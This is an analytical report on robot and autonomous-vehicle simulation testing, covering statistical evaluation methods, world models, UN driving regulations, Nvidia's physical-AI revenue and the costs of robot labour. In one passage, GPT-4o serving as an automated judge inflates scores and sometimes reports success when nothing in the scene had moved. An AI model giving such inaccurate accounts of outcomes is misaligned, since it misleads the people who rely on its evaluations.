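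*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the method, which it called SureSim, on a real robot arm. The team gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They evaluated two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, a large pretrained policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Runs could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a grasp. Each test used 60 paired scores and at least 700 further simulated objects from a public library.

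| Policy and test | Average real score | Correlation per trial | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.25 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | none |

By the formula, a correlation of 0.70 should save about half the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues required confidence intervals that contain the true average at the promised rate with only 60 real scores, whatever the distribution of scores. Such intervals are wide. A looser method, which estimates the best weight from the data, gave narrower intervals in some tests. But in a simulated setting where the researchers knew the true value, its intervals missed that value more often as they added simulated trials.

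More simulation would not have helped much. π0 was run on up to 50,000 extra simulated objects resampled from the library, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. After that, the uncertainty came from the 60 real scores.

The simulator saves little money. For the tomato policy, each of the 60 scores was an average of five real runs, so the simulator saved about 100 runs, or $320 at the drawer lab's cost of $3.20 per run. For π0, with one run per score, it saved about 15 runs, or $48. If the simulator took one engineer-day to build, at $640, it would pay for itself after two tests like the tomato policy's or fourteen like π0's. A developer who tests a new version every week would recover that cost, but a researcher testing one policy for a single paper would not.

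The method assumes that the extra simulated objects are the same mix as the real ones, which Badithela and colleagues had to approximate by filtering the library for similar items. In the four-position test, π0 scored 0.82 on the simulated toys and 0.77 on the library objects. This difference lowers the corrected estimate to about 0.78, although the real average was 0.83. The correction is an improvement if the toys were an unusually easy sample of the objects that matter. But if the library is simply harder than the robot's real job, the correction introduces an error of almost five points, which the confidence interval doesn't account for.

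### Why a good ranking doesn't mean good predictions

A per-trial correlation of 0.70 is not directly comparable to the correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 that Sato and colleagues found between simulated and real success rates. Theirs compare average scores across policies, while $\rho$ compares single trials of one policy.

In an extreme case, three policies succeed on 30%, 60% and 90% of real trials, and a simulator ignores the scene and tosses a weighted coin for each trial. The chance of heads is set to the policy's real success rate. With enough tosses, the simulated success rates approach the real ones, so the correlation across policies approaches 1. But each toss is unrelated to whether the robot succeeded on the matching real trial, so the correlation per trial is zero for each policy and the correction method saves no real trials.

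Chance in the real world has a similar effect. A robot may succeed at a pick once and fail the next time from the same position because the light changed or the object sat a few millimetres to the left. If luck decides most outcomes, even a perfect simulator cannot predict them one by one. To reduce this problem, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs around each real starting position. For the tomato policy, they also averaged the five real runs.

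The strongest recent result on ranking robot policies comes from a learned world model. In the RoboArena benchmark, evaluators at many sites compare competing policies on the same kind of robot arm. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the robots with a video model. It started from the first camera images of real RoboArena episodes and let eight policies act inside the generated video for 30 seconds at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each of the 4,186 runs from 0 to 5, using sampled frames.

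The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The whole evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost $300 at $3 an hour, or seven cents a run before the judge's fees. The same number of real runs at the drawer lab's pace would cost about $13,400.

The scores are less useful as estimates of how often a policy succeeds. In a check of about 100 runs, GPT-4o gave scores roughly a point higher than people, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Objects in the video also tended to fall apart or change shape once the gripper touched them. Jeon and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for progress before the video broke down. When they counted only complete successes, the correlation with the leaderboard fell to 0.901. They don't report a per-trial correlation, so readers can't calculate how many real trials the world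 model would save under the correction method.

The researchers also repainted the backgrounds as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, an operating theatre and five other places where real tests would be difficult. The results had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard from ordinary rooms. The ranking barely changed with the background, which is reassuring about the world model's stability, but the researchers did not check the results with real robots in those places.

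A defender of this kind of testing could reply that eight accurate predictions are good evidence for the ninth. A developer could fit a line to the eight pairs of simulated and real scores and use it to predict a new policy's real score. With a correlation of $r = 0.989$, the scatter around the line is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 15%, of the spread between policies. If real success rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the prediction would typically be off by about three. That is accurate enough to drop the worst five of eight candidates and use the real trials on the other three. The error may grow if developers start training policies in the simulator used to test them.

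### When failures are very rare

The third row of the SureSim results matters most for commercial robots. From the three easier positions, π0 hardly ever failed, and the simulator could not predict which runs would fail. The variance of the paired differences was twice that of the real scores, so the simulated trials added noise. This problem grows as robots improve. If a robot and its simulated copy both fail on 0.1% of picks, $\rho$ is almost exactly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces on the same picks. To reach a $\rho$ of 0.9, the simulator would have to reproduce nine out of ten of those failures.

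There is also a hard limit. Every real failure is either one that the simulator reproduced or one that it missed, so

$$\text{real failure rate} \le \text{simulated failure rate} + \text{rate of missed failures}.$$

Simulated trials can measure the first term to any precision, but measuring the second, the rate of missed failures, requires paired real trials. The $3/r$ rule applies to those too. If 100 paired trials contain no missed failure, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials, and the 3,000 real picks in them would have been enough to prove the claim without a simulator.

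Testers can get around this limit by skipping the uneventful trials. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and that the car must hit the child in fewer than one in a hundred such cases. The situation then causes less than one collision per 100 million miles. By the $3/r$ rule, proving that the car meets this standard takes 300 encounters without a collision, which would require 300 million miles on public roads but only 300 short drives on a test track with a dummy. A simulator can then vary the child's speed, the light and the gap between parked cars thousands of times, with the track runs as its paired trials.

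Testing in simulation works only for situations that somebody has thought of, and it needs an estimate of how often each one occurs. Researchers have estimated a self-driving system's risk using simulations that deliberately oversample dangerous traffic. Badithela and colleagues caution that guarantees based on such simulations can be biased, since the real mix of situations is difficult to model. Driving on real roads is the main source of both the situations and their frequencies, so a company that already has a large fleet can also test better in simulation.

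### Waymo's virtual miles

Waymo offers by far the most practical evidence on this question, because it has both a driverless fleet and a simulator. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, and the company reports billions of miles in virtual worlds, or at least ten for each real one. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, a version of Google DeepMind's Genie 3 adapted to driving. The model generates both the car's camera images and the readings of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

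Because Genie 3 learned from a large amount of video, it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. Engineers can also alter a real drive, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Simulators that only rebuild recorded scenes tend to break down when the car leaves its original route, because they have no images of the street from the new position. The model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a test scene, and a lighter version runs longer scenes with much less computing.

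These abilities are best suited to finding faults. If the simulated car hits the elephant, engineers learn something from a few minutes of computing, and they can check the cause on a track. They learn much less from a thousand simulated encounters without a collision, because there are no real ones to compare them with.

Generated sensor data is probably still a small part of the billions of simulated miles. At 25 miles an hour, a billion miles is 40 million hours of driving. At $1.87 an hour, the fast robot version of Cosmos 3 Nano would cost $75 million to generate a single low-resolution camera view of that driving, and a Waymo car has many cameras as well as lidar. Cheaper simulations can leave out the images and test only the driving decisions, giving the software the position of every other car and pedestrian.

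Waymo's announcement does not give the rate at which simulated and real outcomes agree, the number of virtual miles driven with the current software, or the cost of a simulated mile. Without the agreement rate, outsiders cannot convert billions of virtual miles into an equivalent number of real ones. Waymo describes simulation as preparation for the road and one of three pillars of its safety work, and does not claim that virtual miles replace road miles.

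### What regulators accept

Regulators have reached a similar position. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

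Neither text requires 275 million miles. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft had no single pass mark for performance. Instead, the manufacturer submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and road trials, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and reporting on their performance.

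Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that track and road tests have to be credible too. A track test with a cardboard child can be as misleading as a poor simulation. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests, according to the session reports published with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. No affordable test before launch can establish a death rate, so regulators check the company's methods first and monitor its safety record afterwards.

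The authority that approves a vehicle can run its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also allow these tests to be virtual, provided they stay within the limits of the simulation software. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, a virtual test can catch a false or careless report, but it will repeat any error in the simulator.

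The rules are not yet in force everywhere, and may not be in force anywhere. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of the global regulation to put into its own law, as described in the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on testing methods, and is taking comments until July 2027.

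Some of the hardest questions about simulation remain open. In October the Commission listed testing and credibility provisions for a second phase of work. Japan raised the problem of *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to steering. Engineers can see little of how such a model reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce a mistake. That makes it hard to argue in a safety case that a fault found in simulation is the same one that would occur on the road.

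In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati, the international motoring federation's advocacy director, called the rules a beginning and said that the "true test" would be operational experience. Only experience on the road can include situations that nobody thought to test. But some failures on the road happen to real people, which is the best argument for finding as many as possible in simulation first.

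Virtual testing may soon spread to ordinary vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to use the automated-driving text as the model for letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with virtual ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. They had not yet agreed on safety margins, the skills auditors need, or levels of credibility, meaning how much proof a simulation needs for a given use.

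In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on assessing simulation evidence for medical devices. A company first states what question the simulation will help to answer. It then rates the risk of relying on the simulation by how much the decision rests on it rather than on other evidence, and by how badly a wrong decision could hurt a patient. A simulation that only picks which size of hip implant to test on the bench needs modest proof, because the bench test still follows. One that replaces the bench test needs much more, including comparisons with physical measurements. The guidance covers models built on physics and other known mechanisms but not models that learn from data, so a learned world model like Waymo's or the one in *RoboWorld* would fall outside it.

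## Who pays for simulation today

Regulators want evidence from simulation and developers rely on it, but sales of simulation software for robots are hard to find. The firms that spend most on simulation tools design cars, aircraft and chips, and bought such tools long before anyone spoke of physical AI. Companies that make simulators for training robots mostly give them away, use them only in-house or are too new to have revenue. Nvidia earns about $10 billion a year from physical AI, but probably only a little of that comes from simulation software.

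### The buyers

Car makers and driverless-car companies have the largest budgets. In the year to July 2026, the car industry bought $8 billion of Nvidia equipment to run on its own premises, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). This equipment can simulate traffic, train a driving policy or run an office chatbot, and Nvidia does not break down the spending by use.

Robot developers earn far less. *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路* (刘, 2026) reports that humanoid makers worldwide shipped a little over 10,000 machines in 2025 and disclosed less than $1 billion in combined revenue. Shipments have since risen steeply, but most buyers still want humanoids for research, display or collecting training data. Sellers of simulation compete for the money that firms spend on humanoids to record demonstrations.

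Investors therefore pay many of the robot developers' bills. Skild AI, which is building a general-purpose robot policy, raised $1.4 billion (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI*). Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimates that roughly 70% of venture funding in AI goes to computing. If Skild follows that pattern, it will spend almost $1 billion on computing, about as much as the combined revenue that humanoid makers disclosed in 2025.

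Amazon already has robots at work and can pay for simulation from its own revenue. In August 2026 it agreed to adopt Nvidia's Omniverse and Isaac simulation software, Cosmos world models and Jetson onboard computers for its warehouse robots.

Engineering firms are the oldest customers for simulation. Their software divides a car body, for example, into millions of small pieces and calculates how each one bends and pushes on its neighbours in a crash. A simulated crash can save a prototype that a real test would destroy, so an expensive licence may pay for itself quickly. Builders of digital twins buy similar tools for whole factories and cities. *World Labs* (Chen, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which 86% of manufacturing executives saw a use for digital twins in their operations, though seeing a use doesn't commit them to buying one. Blackshark.ai, which builds a digital twin of the whole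 Earth from satellite images and counts Microsoft as a client, had raised only $35 million by the end of 2025.

Game and film studios need simulated places that look good, whether or not the physics is right. Chen puts the cost of a major title at over $300 million, with 30–40% of that, or at least $90 million, spent on three-dimensional modelling and design. A synthetic dataset for training robots costs more than $100,000. The modelling and design for one major title can cost as much as several hundred of these datasets, so start-ups that generate three-dimensional scenes tend to approach studios first.

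### What Nvidia counts as physical AI

On Nvidia's earnings call in February 2026, Kress reported that physical AI had contributed "north of $6 billion" in fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January. By late August, Jensen Huang put the business at nearly $10 billion a year and predicted it would reach $100 billion, according to Traderzeitung's *NVIDIA* (2026). Parekh, citing a Wall Street Journal report, also gives about $10 billion and says it covers robots, cars and drones.

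These figures come from executives and the press. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* has no line for physical AI. The closest is automotive, at $2.35 billion of $215.9 billion in total revenue. Even if all automotive revenue counts as physical AI, more than $3.6 billion of physical AI revenue must have come from other lines, most likely from servers that developers use for training and simulation.

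| Nvidia revenue | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Physical AI, from the earnings call | Year to January 2026 | over $6 billion |
| Automotive, from the accounts | Year to January 2026 | $2.35 billion |
| Equipment on car companies' own premises | Year to July 2026 | $8 billion |
| Physical AI, from Huang and press reports | Yearly rate, August 2026 | about $10 billion |

Even without robots, the automotive line and the car industry's own equipment add up to about $10.3 billion, slightly more than the whole physical AI figure. The figures cover different periods, and Nvidia presumably leaves some of the equipment out of physical AI, such as servers that a car maker uses for office work. But the sum suggests that cars account for most of the category.

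Outsiders will find it harder to check such figures in future, because Nvidia (2026) changed its reporting in May and now groups robotics and cars with PCs, game consoles and workstations under Edge Computing. The group took in $6.4 billion in the quarter to April. In the last quarter under the old system, cars brought in only about a tenth of the revenue from the business lines that now seem to make up the group.

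Physical AI also accounts for a small share of Nvidia's revenue. At about $10 billion a year, it was 3.3% of the company's revenue over the preceding twelve months, up from about 2.8% in fiscal 2026. Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or roughly $10 billion every eight days.

Huang expects the business to grow tenfold within a decade, which requires growth of about 26% a year, well below the 65% that Nvidia as a whole grew in fiscal 2026. Parekh reports that at an event in San Francisco in July, Huang said AI can already produce video of someone lifting a glass, so he saw no reason why a robot could not learn to lift one too. But video doesn't record force, and a robot that grips too hard will break the glass. Huang's forecast doesn't depend on video alone, though, because Nvidia also sells the computers inside the machines.

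That matters especially in China, which ships 97% of the world's humanoids and is Nvidia's most eager physical AI customer, according to Parekh. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips there, but allows it to sell chips for robots and cars. Nvidia can therefore earn money from the computer inside a Chinese robot more easily than from the servers that simulate the robot. Sales of its older H200 data-centre chips to China came to less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

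### Free models, paid hardware

Developers pay no licence fee for Cosmos 3, Nvidia's most capable family of world models, but they need processors to run it. Nvidia refers developers without processors to cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Microsoft, all of which buy Nvidia chips. It also offers the models packaged as its own NIM software services. Nvidia also sells the computers that developers must put in every robot once they have a working policy.

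The cost of a free model is small for a company that sells hardware. Suppose the model costs $C$ to develop, and Nvidia keeps a share $m$ of each dollar of hardware sales after paying to make the hardware. The release pays for itself once it brings in extra hardware sales $H$ of

$$H \ge \frac{C}{m}.$$

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so $m$ is 0.75. If training the smaller Cosmos 3 model used its 2,048 GPUs continuously for 90 days, the run cost $13.3 million at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Nvidia would recover that from $17.7 million of extra hardware sales, less than 0.2% of its physical AI revenue. Even if salaries, data and failed runs multiplied the cost by ten, the sales needed would be under 2% of that revenue.

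Customers can generate that much demand. A developer who wants 100,000 hours of video from the fast robot version needs 62,500 GPU-hours, enough to keep seven GPUs busy for a year, before training any policy on the video. A few hundred such developers would cover the cost of the model. A start-up that spent the same amount on training but had no chips to sell would have to recover the money from fees while competing with a free product.

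Two decades ago Nvidia paired its chips with CUDA, software that lets programmers use them for general calculation, and developers built so much on it that switching to another chip became expensive. Parekh sees physical AI as a repeat, with Cosmos and the robot policy GR00T in place of CUDA. In August 2026 Nvidia struck a $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face, the website from which developers download Cosmos and many rival models.

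The comparison with CUDA is weak in one respect: CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, while skilled developers can adapt an open model to run on another maker's. In its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, Nvidia warns investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms. A free world model therefore helps Nvidia only as long as its chips remain the cheapest or easiest way to run one.

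Some of the demand also comes from firms that Nvidia finances. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including, it says, AI developers that buy its products. Its robotics investments include Skild AI, Figure and Neura Robotics. Few outsiders can tell how much of the $10 billion would remain if Nvidia and other investors stopped funding the customers.

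### Engineering simulation and the price of Ansys

Engineering simulation is the best evidence that companies will pay for simulation software itself. In July 2025 Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, completed its purchase of Ansys for about $35 billion. Ansys makes programs that calculate stress, heat, airflow and radio waves in products from phones to aircraft engines. Its revenue was about $2.5 billion in 2024, so Synopsys paid roughly fourteen times annual sales.

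Chen forecasts that the whole market for simulation and computer-aided engineering software will grow 8.5% a year to reach $19.2 billion by 2030, which implies about $12.8 billion in 2025. Nvidia's yearly research budget, which Kress put at nearly $20 billion, is larger than that.

Most of this software has little to do with training robots. An engineer may run one accurate simulation of a turbine blade for hours, while a robot policy needs millions of quick, rough attempts. The engineering and robot simulation businesses may move closer together, because Nvidia has partnerships with Synopsys, Siemens and Dassault Systèmes to run their customers' engineering software on its chips and connect it to Omniverse. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares in December 2025. An engineering firm that already has an accurate model of its gripper could reuse it in a robot simulator and save part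 of the cost of building the scene.

An engineering firm compares the cost of a simulation licence with the cost of a prototype. Simulation for robot training is hard to price in the same way, because developers can use free programs such as Isaac Lab and mjlab.

### World-model start-ups

World Labs sells computer-generated three-dimensional scenes. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet picture database, founded the company with three colleagues in January 2024. Its product, Marble, turns a picture or written description into a scene that users can explore and export to game engines such as Unreal and Unity. Each scene consists of many small, semi-transparent blobs of colour, so its objects have no weight or friction until a robot developer adds them, as with scenes reconstructed from photographs.

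World Labs had raised $230 million by December 2025, and Chen described it as pre-revenue. It had begun selling subscriptions, at $20 to $95 a month, only weeks earlier. Its online community had nearly 3,000 members, and if each had paid $20 a month, the income would have been about $700,000 a year. In February 2026 the company announced another $1 billion of funding, including $200 million from Autodesk, which makes design software. Nvidia has also invested, although Chen says the two could become competitors if Nvidia moves further into generating three-dimensional scenes.

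AMI Labs is further from having anything to sell. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded it to build world models that predict compact summaries of a scene, the approach behind V-JEPA 2. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch at the time that the company would start with basic research and that people should not expect revenue within months.

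Together the two start-ups have raised about $2.3 billion, nearly as much as Ansys's revenue in its last full year as an independent company. Their investors are betting on future customers, so the funding is weak evidence of current demand.

| Seller | What customers pay for | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All engineering simulation vendors | Software for testing product designs | about $12.8 billion (2025, implied by a forecast) |
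| Ansys | Software for testing product designs | about $2.5 billion (2024) |
| Nvidia's physical AI business | Mostly servers and chips, probably | about $10 billion (August 2026) |
| World Labs | Generated three-dimensional scenes | little or none (December 2025) |
| AMI Labs | Nothing yet | none (March 2026) |

Ansys's sales are part of the first row, and some of the Nvidia equipment runs engineering software, so the rows don't add up to a market total.

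### Why the market for tools could be large

Developers need simulation repeatedly because they have to test every new version of a policy, and every new site or product can require another scene. Kress expects robotaxi fleets to grow from thousands of vehicles in 2025 to millions over the next decade. Developers would need to check each software update for such a fleet before release.

Customers can need simulation regularly and still spend little on it. Suppose the invented country's 100,000 warehouse robots work in 1,000 warehouses, and four times a year each warehouse pays an engineer $640 for a day's work updating its simulated scene. The total is about $2.6 million a year, compared with $1 billion in annual robot sales. Simulation would take in the $30 million assumed at the start only if each warehouse spent $30,000 a year. That is possible if its goods change constantly or errors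 are expensive, but the cost of building scenes is falling.

Learned world models could raise spending on simulation by covering things that physics engines handle badly, such as rope, or that developers could not afford to build by hand. Nvidia already lists companies that use Cosmos for security cameras and city monitoring, which involve no robots. Generated video also costs far more per simulated hour than a physics engine does, but most of that money goes to whoever owns the processors. If the model is free, none of it has to go to the model's maker.

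Regulation may be the strongest support for paid simulation software. The new United Nations rules for driverless vehicles require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, and proving that a simulator matches reality takes many physical tests. A specialist vendor could do part of that work once and charge many manufacturers for the result, as engineering-software vendors already do. The simulator would still have to be checked against each car model's brakes and cameras, which limits the saving. The rules also still require track and road tests, so simulation raises a manufacturer's testing costs at first and lowers them only if regulators accept fewer physical tests.

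### Why toolmakers may earn little

Free software limits what anybody can charge for simulation. A paid basic simulator has to offer something the free releases lack, such as proof of accuracy, support or a library of realistic objects. Nvidia also gives some of its world-model competitors a reason to join it. Runway, Black Forest Labs and other developers in its Cosmos Coalition contribute models and research, and can use Nvidia's cloud computers for large training runs.

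The companies with the most money for simulation can also build their own. Waymo has an in-house simulator and can draw on Google DeepMind, which has the same parent company. Nvidia still counts Waymo as a customer, so a company that needs no outside simulator may still need outside chips. Amazon also has the engineers and robots to build its own simulator, yet it adopted Nvidia's software. That decision was part of a much larger deal, however, in which Amazon's cloud business is adding two million Nvidia GPUs.

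Toolmakers also tend to collect a small share of the sales of the industries they serve, and chip design is a good test, because every advanced chip depends on simulation. An error in a finished chip can cost millions of dollars and months of delay, so designers simulate exhaustively and pay well for software. The ESD Alliance, the design-software trade group, counted about $19 billion of revenue in 2024. The Semiconductor Industry Association put worldwide chip sales that year at about $628 billion. The toolmakers' share was

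$$\frac{19}{628} \approx 3\%.$$

Roughly a third of the $19 billion came from licences for ready-made parts of circuits, which are closer to components than to tools. Excluding those licences, the share is about 2%. The share has probably fallen since 2024, because sales of AI chips have risen fast. Nvidia's revenue alone grew by $85 billion in fiscal 2026, more than four times what the design-software industry earned in 2024.

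Game engines are a second comparison. In 2024, Epic Games' standard licence for Unreal charged 5% of a game's revenue above the first $1 million. Unity, its main competitor, earned about $600 million that year from its engine and related tools, and about twice as much from advertising and other services that help games make money.

In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that humanoid robot sales could reach $38 billion a year by 2035. As an illustration, toolmakers would earn the amounts below if the same ratios applied to those sales.

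| Toolmakers' share | Where the ratio comes from | Yearly revenue on $38 billion of humanoid sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Chip-design software without circuit licences | $0.8 billion |
| 3% | Chip-design software with circuit licences | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | Unreal's royalty | $1.9 billion |

Even the highest figure is less than Ansys earned in 2024. For toolmakers to earn $100 billion a year at a 3% share, customers would have to buy more than $3 trillion of machines a year.

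The 3% could be too low for robots, because a robot policy keeps changing as the robot meets new goods and places, while a chip design is finished when the factory starts making it. Young industries also spend on tools before they have much to sell, as humanoid developers are now doing with investors' money. But the 3% could also be too high, because mistakes usually cost less in robotics. A software update can often correct a faulty policy, whereas a faulty chip has to be made again. Developers can also copy one trained policy onto every robot they sell, so spending on simulation may depend more on the number of developers and tasks than on the number of robots.

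A chip supplier earns money on each robot that uses its chips. If every $50,000 robot in the invented country contained a $3,000 computer, the supplier would take in $60 million a year from sales of 20,000 robots. That is twice what toolmakers would earn at 3% of robot sales, so the supplier could give its simulator away and still take in more than they would.

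## What an hour of robot work costs the buyer

Customers will buy robots in large numbers only if robots do the work more cheaply than people. A robot that costs $3 an hour to own can still cost nearly as much as a $25-an-hour worker for the same amount of work, because today's robots are slow and need supervision. In a simple cost model, speed and supervision affect the cost of the work at least as much as the robot's price does.

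### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A *human-equivalent hour* is the amount of work one person does in an hour. A robot at a quarter of human speed needs four hours to do it, and the buyer pays for all four:

$$C = \frac{k + m + s}{v} + f$$

Here $k$ is the robot's price divided by the hours it works over its life, $m$ is upkeep per operating hour, $s$ is supervision per operating hour, and $v$ is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's. The last term, $f$, is the cost of damaged goods and lost production per human-equivalent hour.

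Voigt and Haddadin taught a robot arm to plug in connectors, drive screws and do other assembly jobs for four industrial companies. Their paper, *Models Matter* (2026), spreads the system's $60,000 cost over 20,000 hours, or five years of two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year. The hourly cost, $k$, is then $3. The arm worked at a quarter to a third of human speed, so a human-equivalent hour costs $12 at the slower speed.

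This leaves out supervision. If one person earning $30 an hour looks after ten robots, $s$ is $3 and the cost doubles:

$$\frac{3 + 0 + 3}{0.25} + 0 = \$24.$$

The warehouse picker in the earlier examples costs $25 an hour, so the robot saves $1 per human-equivalent hour, before any upkeep.

Voigt and Haddadin left out the supervisor because their system was so reliable. It completed each of the four jobs 50 times, and the only failure was one step of one job. But by the $3/r$ rule, 50 runs without a failure show only that fewer than 6% of runs fail. A factory would want a longer record before leaving the robots unsupervised at night.

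### Which numbers matter most

The table changes one number at a time from the $24 example. The first four rows halve or double it.

| What changes | Better case | Cost | Worse case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a person | One half | $12 | One eighth | $48 |
| Price of the robot | $30,000 | $18 | $120,000 | $36 |
| Operating hours a year | 8,000 | $18 | 2,000 | $36 |
| Robots per supervisor | 20 | $18 | 5 | $36 |
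| Yearly upkeep, as a share of the price | None | $24 | 33% | $44 |
| Damage per failed task, at 12 failures per human-equivalent hour | None | $24 | $1 | $36 |

The robot's speed matters most because every hourly cost is divided by it. But the amount of supervision varies by more than a factor of two in practice. A pilot project with one person watching each robot would pay $132 per human-equivalent hour.

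The number of robots that one person can supervise depends largely on how often they fail. If a person makes 300 picks an hour, a robot working at a quarter of that speed makes 75. At the 96% success rate that humanoids achieved at Mercedes-Benz, it fails three times an hour. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, one supervisor can keep up with at most ten robots.

| Success rate | Failures per robot per hour | Robots per supervisor | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
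|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 | 4 | $42 |
| 96% | 3 | 10 | $24 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 40 | $15 |
| 99.9% | 0.075 | 400 | $12.30 |

Raising the success rate from 96% to 99% saves $9 an hour, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves less than $3. The second improvement is still worth a lot where failures are expensive. If each failed pick stopped a production line at a cost of $100, a robot with a 99.9% success rate would cause $30 of losses per human-equivalent hour.

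Speed is also worth less when supervisors spend all their time fixing failures. A robot that works twice as fast at the same success rate fails twice as often per hour, so one person can look after only five of them. The cost then falls from $24 to $18 instead of halving to $12.

Upkeep is the least certain cost. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, assumes that maintaining a humanoid costs 33% of its price each year, compared with about 10% for a car. His *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts electricity at only three cents an hour. Hands may be the main upkeep expense, since advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, according to *Humanoid robots 2026* by the consultancy Roland Berger. If replacing them costs a tenth of the robot's price each year, the cost of a human-equivalent hour rises from $24 to $30.

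Running the AI could cost more than any of this. Todd's early estimate was up to $10 an hour, which would add up to $40 to the cost of doing what a person does in an hour if the robot works at a quarter of human speed. But Todd expects the cost of running the AI to fall about threefold a year, which would bring $10 down to about $1 in two years. A robot that runs a small policy on its own computer avoids most of this expense.

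Few humanoids come close to 4,000 hours a year. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, one of Figure's humanoids placed sheet-metal parts for welding in ten-hour weekday shifts for ten months, BMW Group reports. According to BMWBlog, it logged about 1,250 operating hours, a little over half the length of those shifts and equivalent to 1,500 hours a year. At that rate, a $60,000 robot would cost $8 an operating hour over five years, and the human-equivalent hour would cost $44. The pilot was meant to teach BMW how to use humanoids, so later robots should work longer hours.

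Batteries also limit how many hours a robot can work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve. Workers can swap batteries in minutes. Fast charging is another option, but it shortens battery life. A fixed arm doesn't have this limit because it runs on wall power.

### Payback periods

Buyers often ask how soon a robot will save what it cost. If $P$ is its price, $H$ its operating hours a year and $h$ the hourly cost of the person it replaces, the payback period in years is

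$$T = \frac{P}{H\,[\,v(h - f) - m - s\,]}.$$

In the $24 example, the robot does $6.25 worth of a picker's work each hour and costs $3 an hour to supervise. It therefore saves $13,000 a year and takes 4.6 years to pay back $60,000, just inside its five-year life. Payback would take 2.1 years if the robot replaced someone who costs $40 an hour, and 7.5 years, longer than the robot lasts, if it replaced someone who costs $20.

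Published claims are much more optimistic. The market research company IDTechEx estimates that by 2026 a humanoid in the United States could pay for itself in about six months at high utilisation, or 15 months at medium utilisation. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* reports these figures but not the wage, speed or working hours behind them. IDTechEx also puts the average price of a humanoid at $114,700 in 2024 and $37,000 in 2030. If the price falls by the same percentage each year, it will be about $79,000 in 2026.

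At that price, a six-month payback requires savings of $157,000 a year. Even without upkeep or supervision, the robot would have to do 6,300 hours of a $25-an-hour worker's job a year, or 17 hours every day. If the worker costs $40 an hour, it would have to do 3,900 hours. The 15-month payback requires 2,500 hours at the $25 wage. The robot in the $24 example does 1,000 hours. IDTechEx warns that an hour of a robot's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

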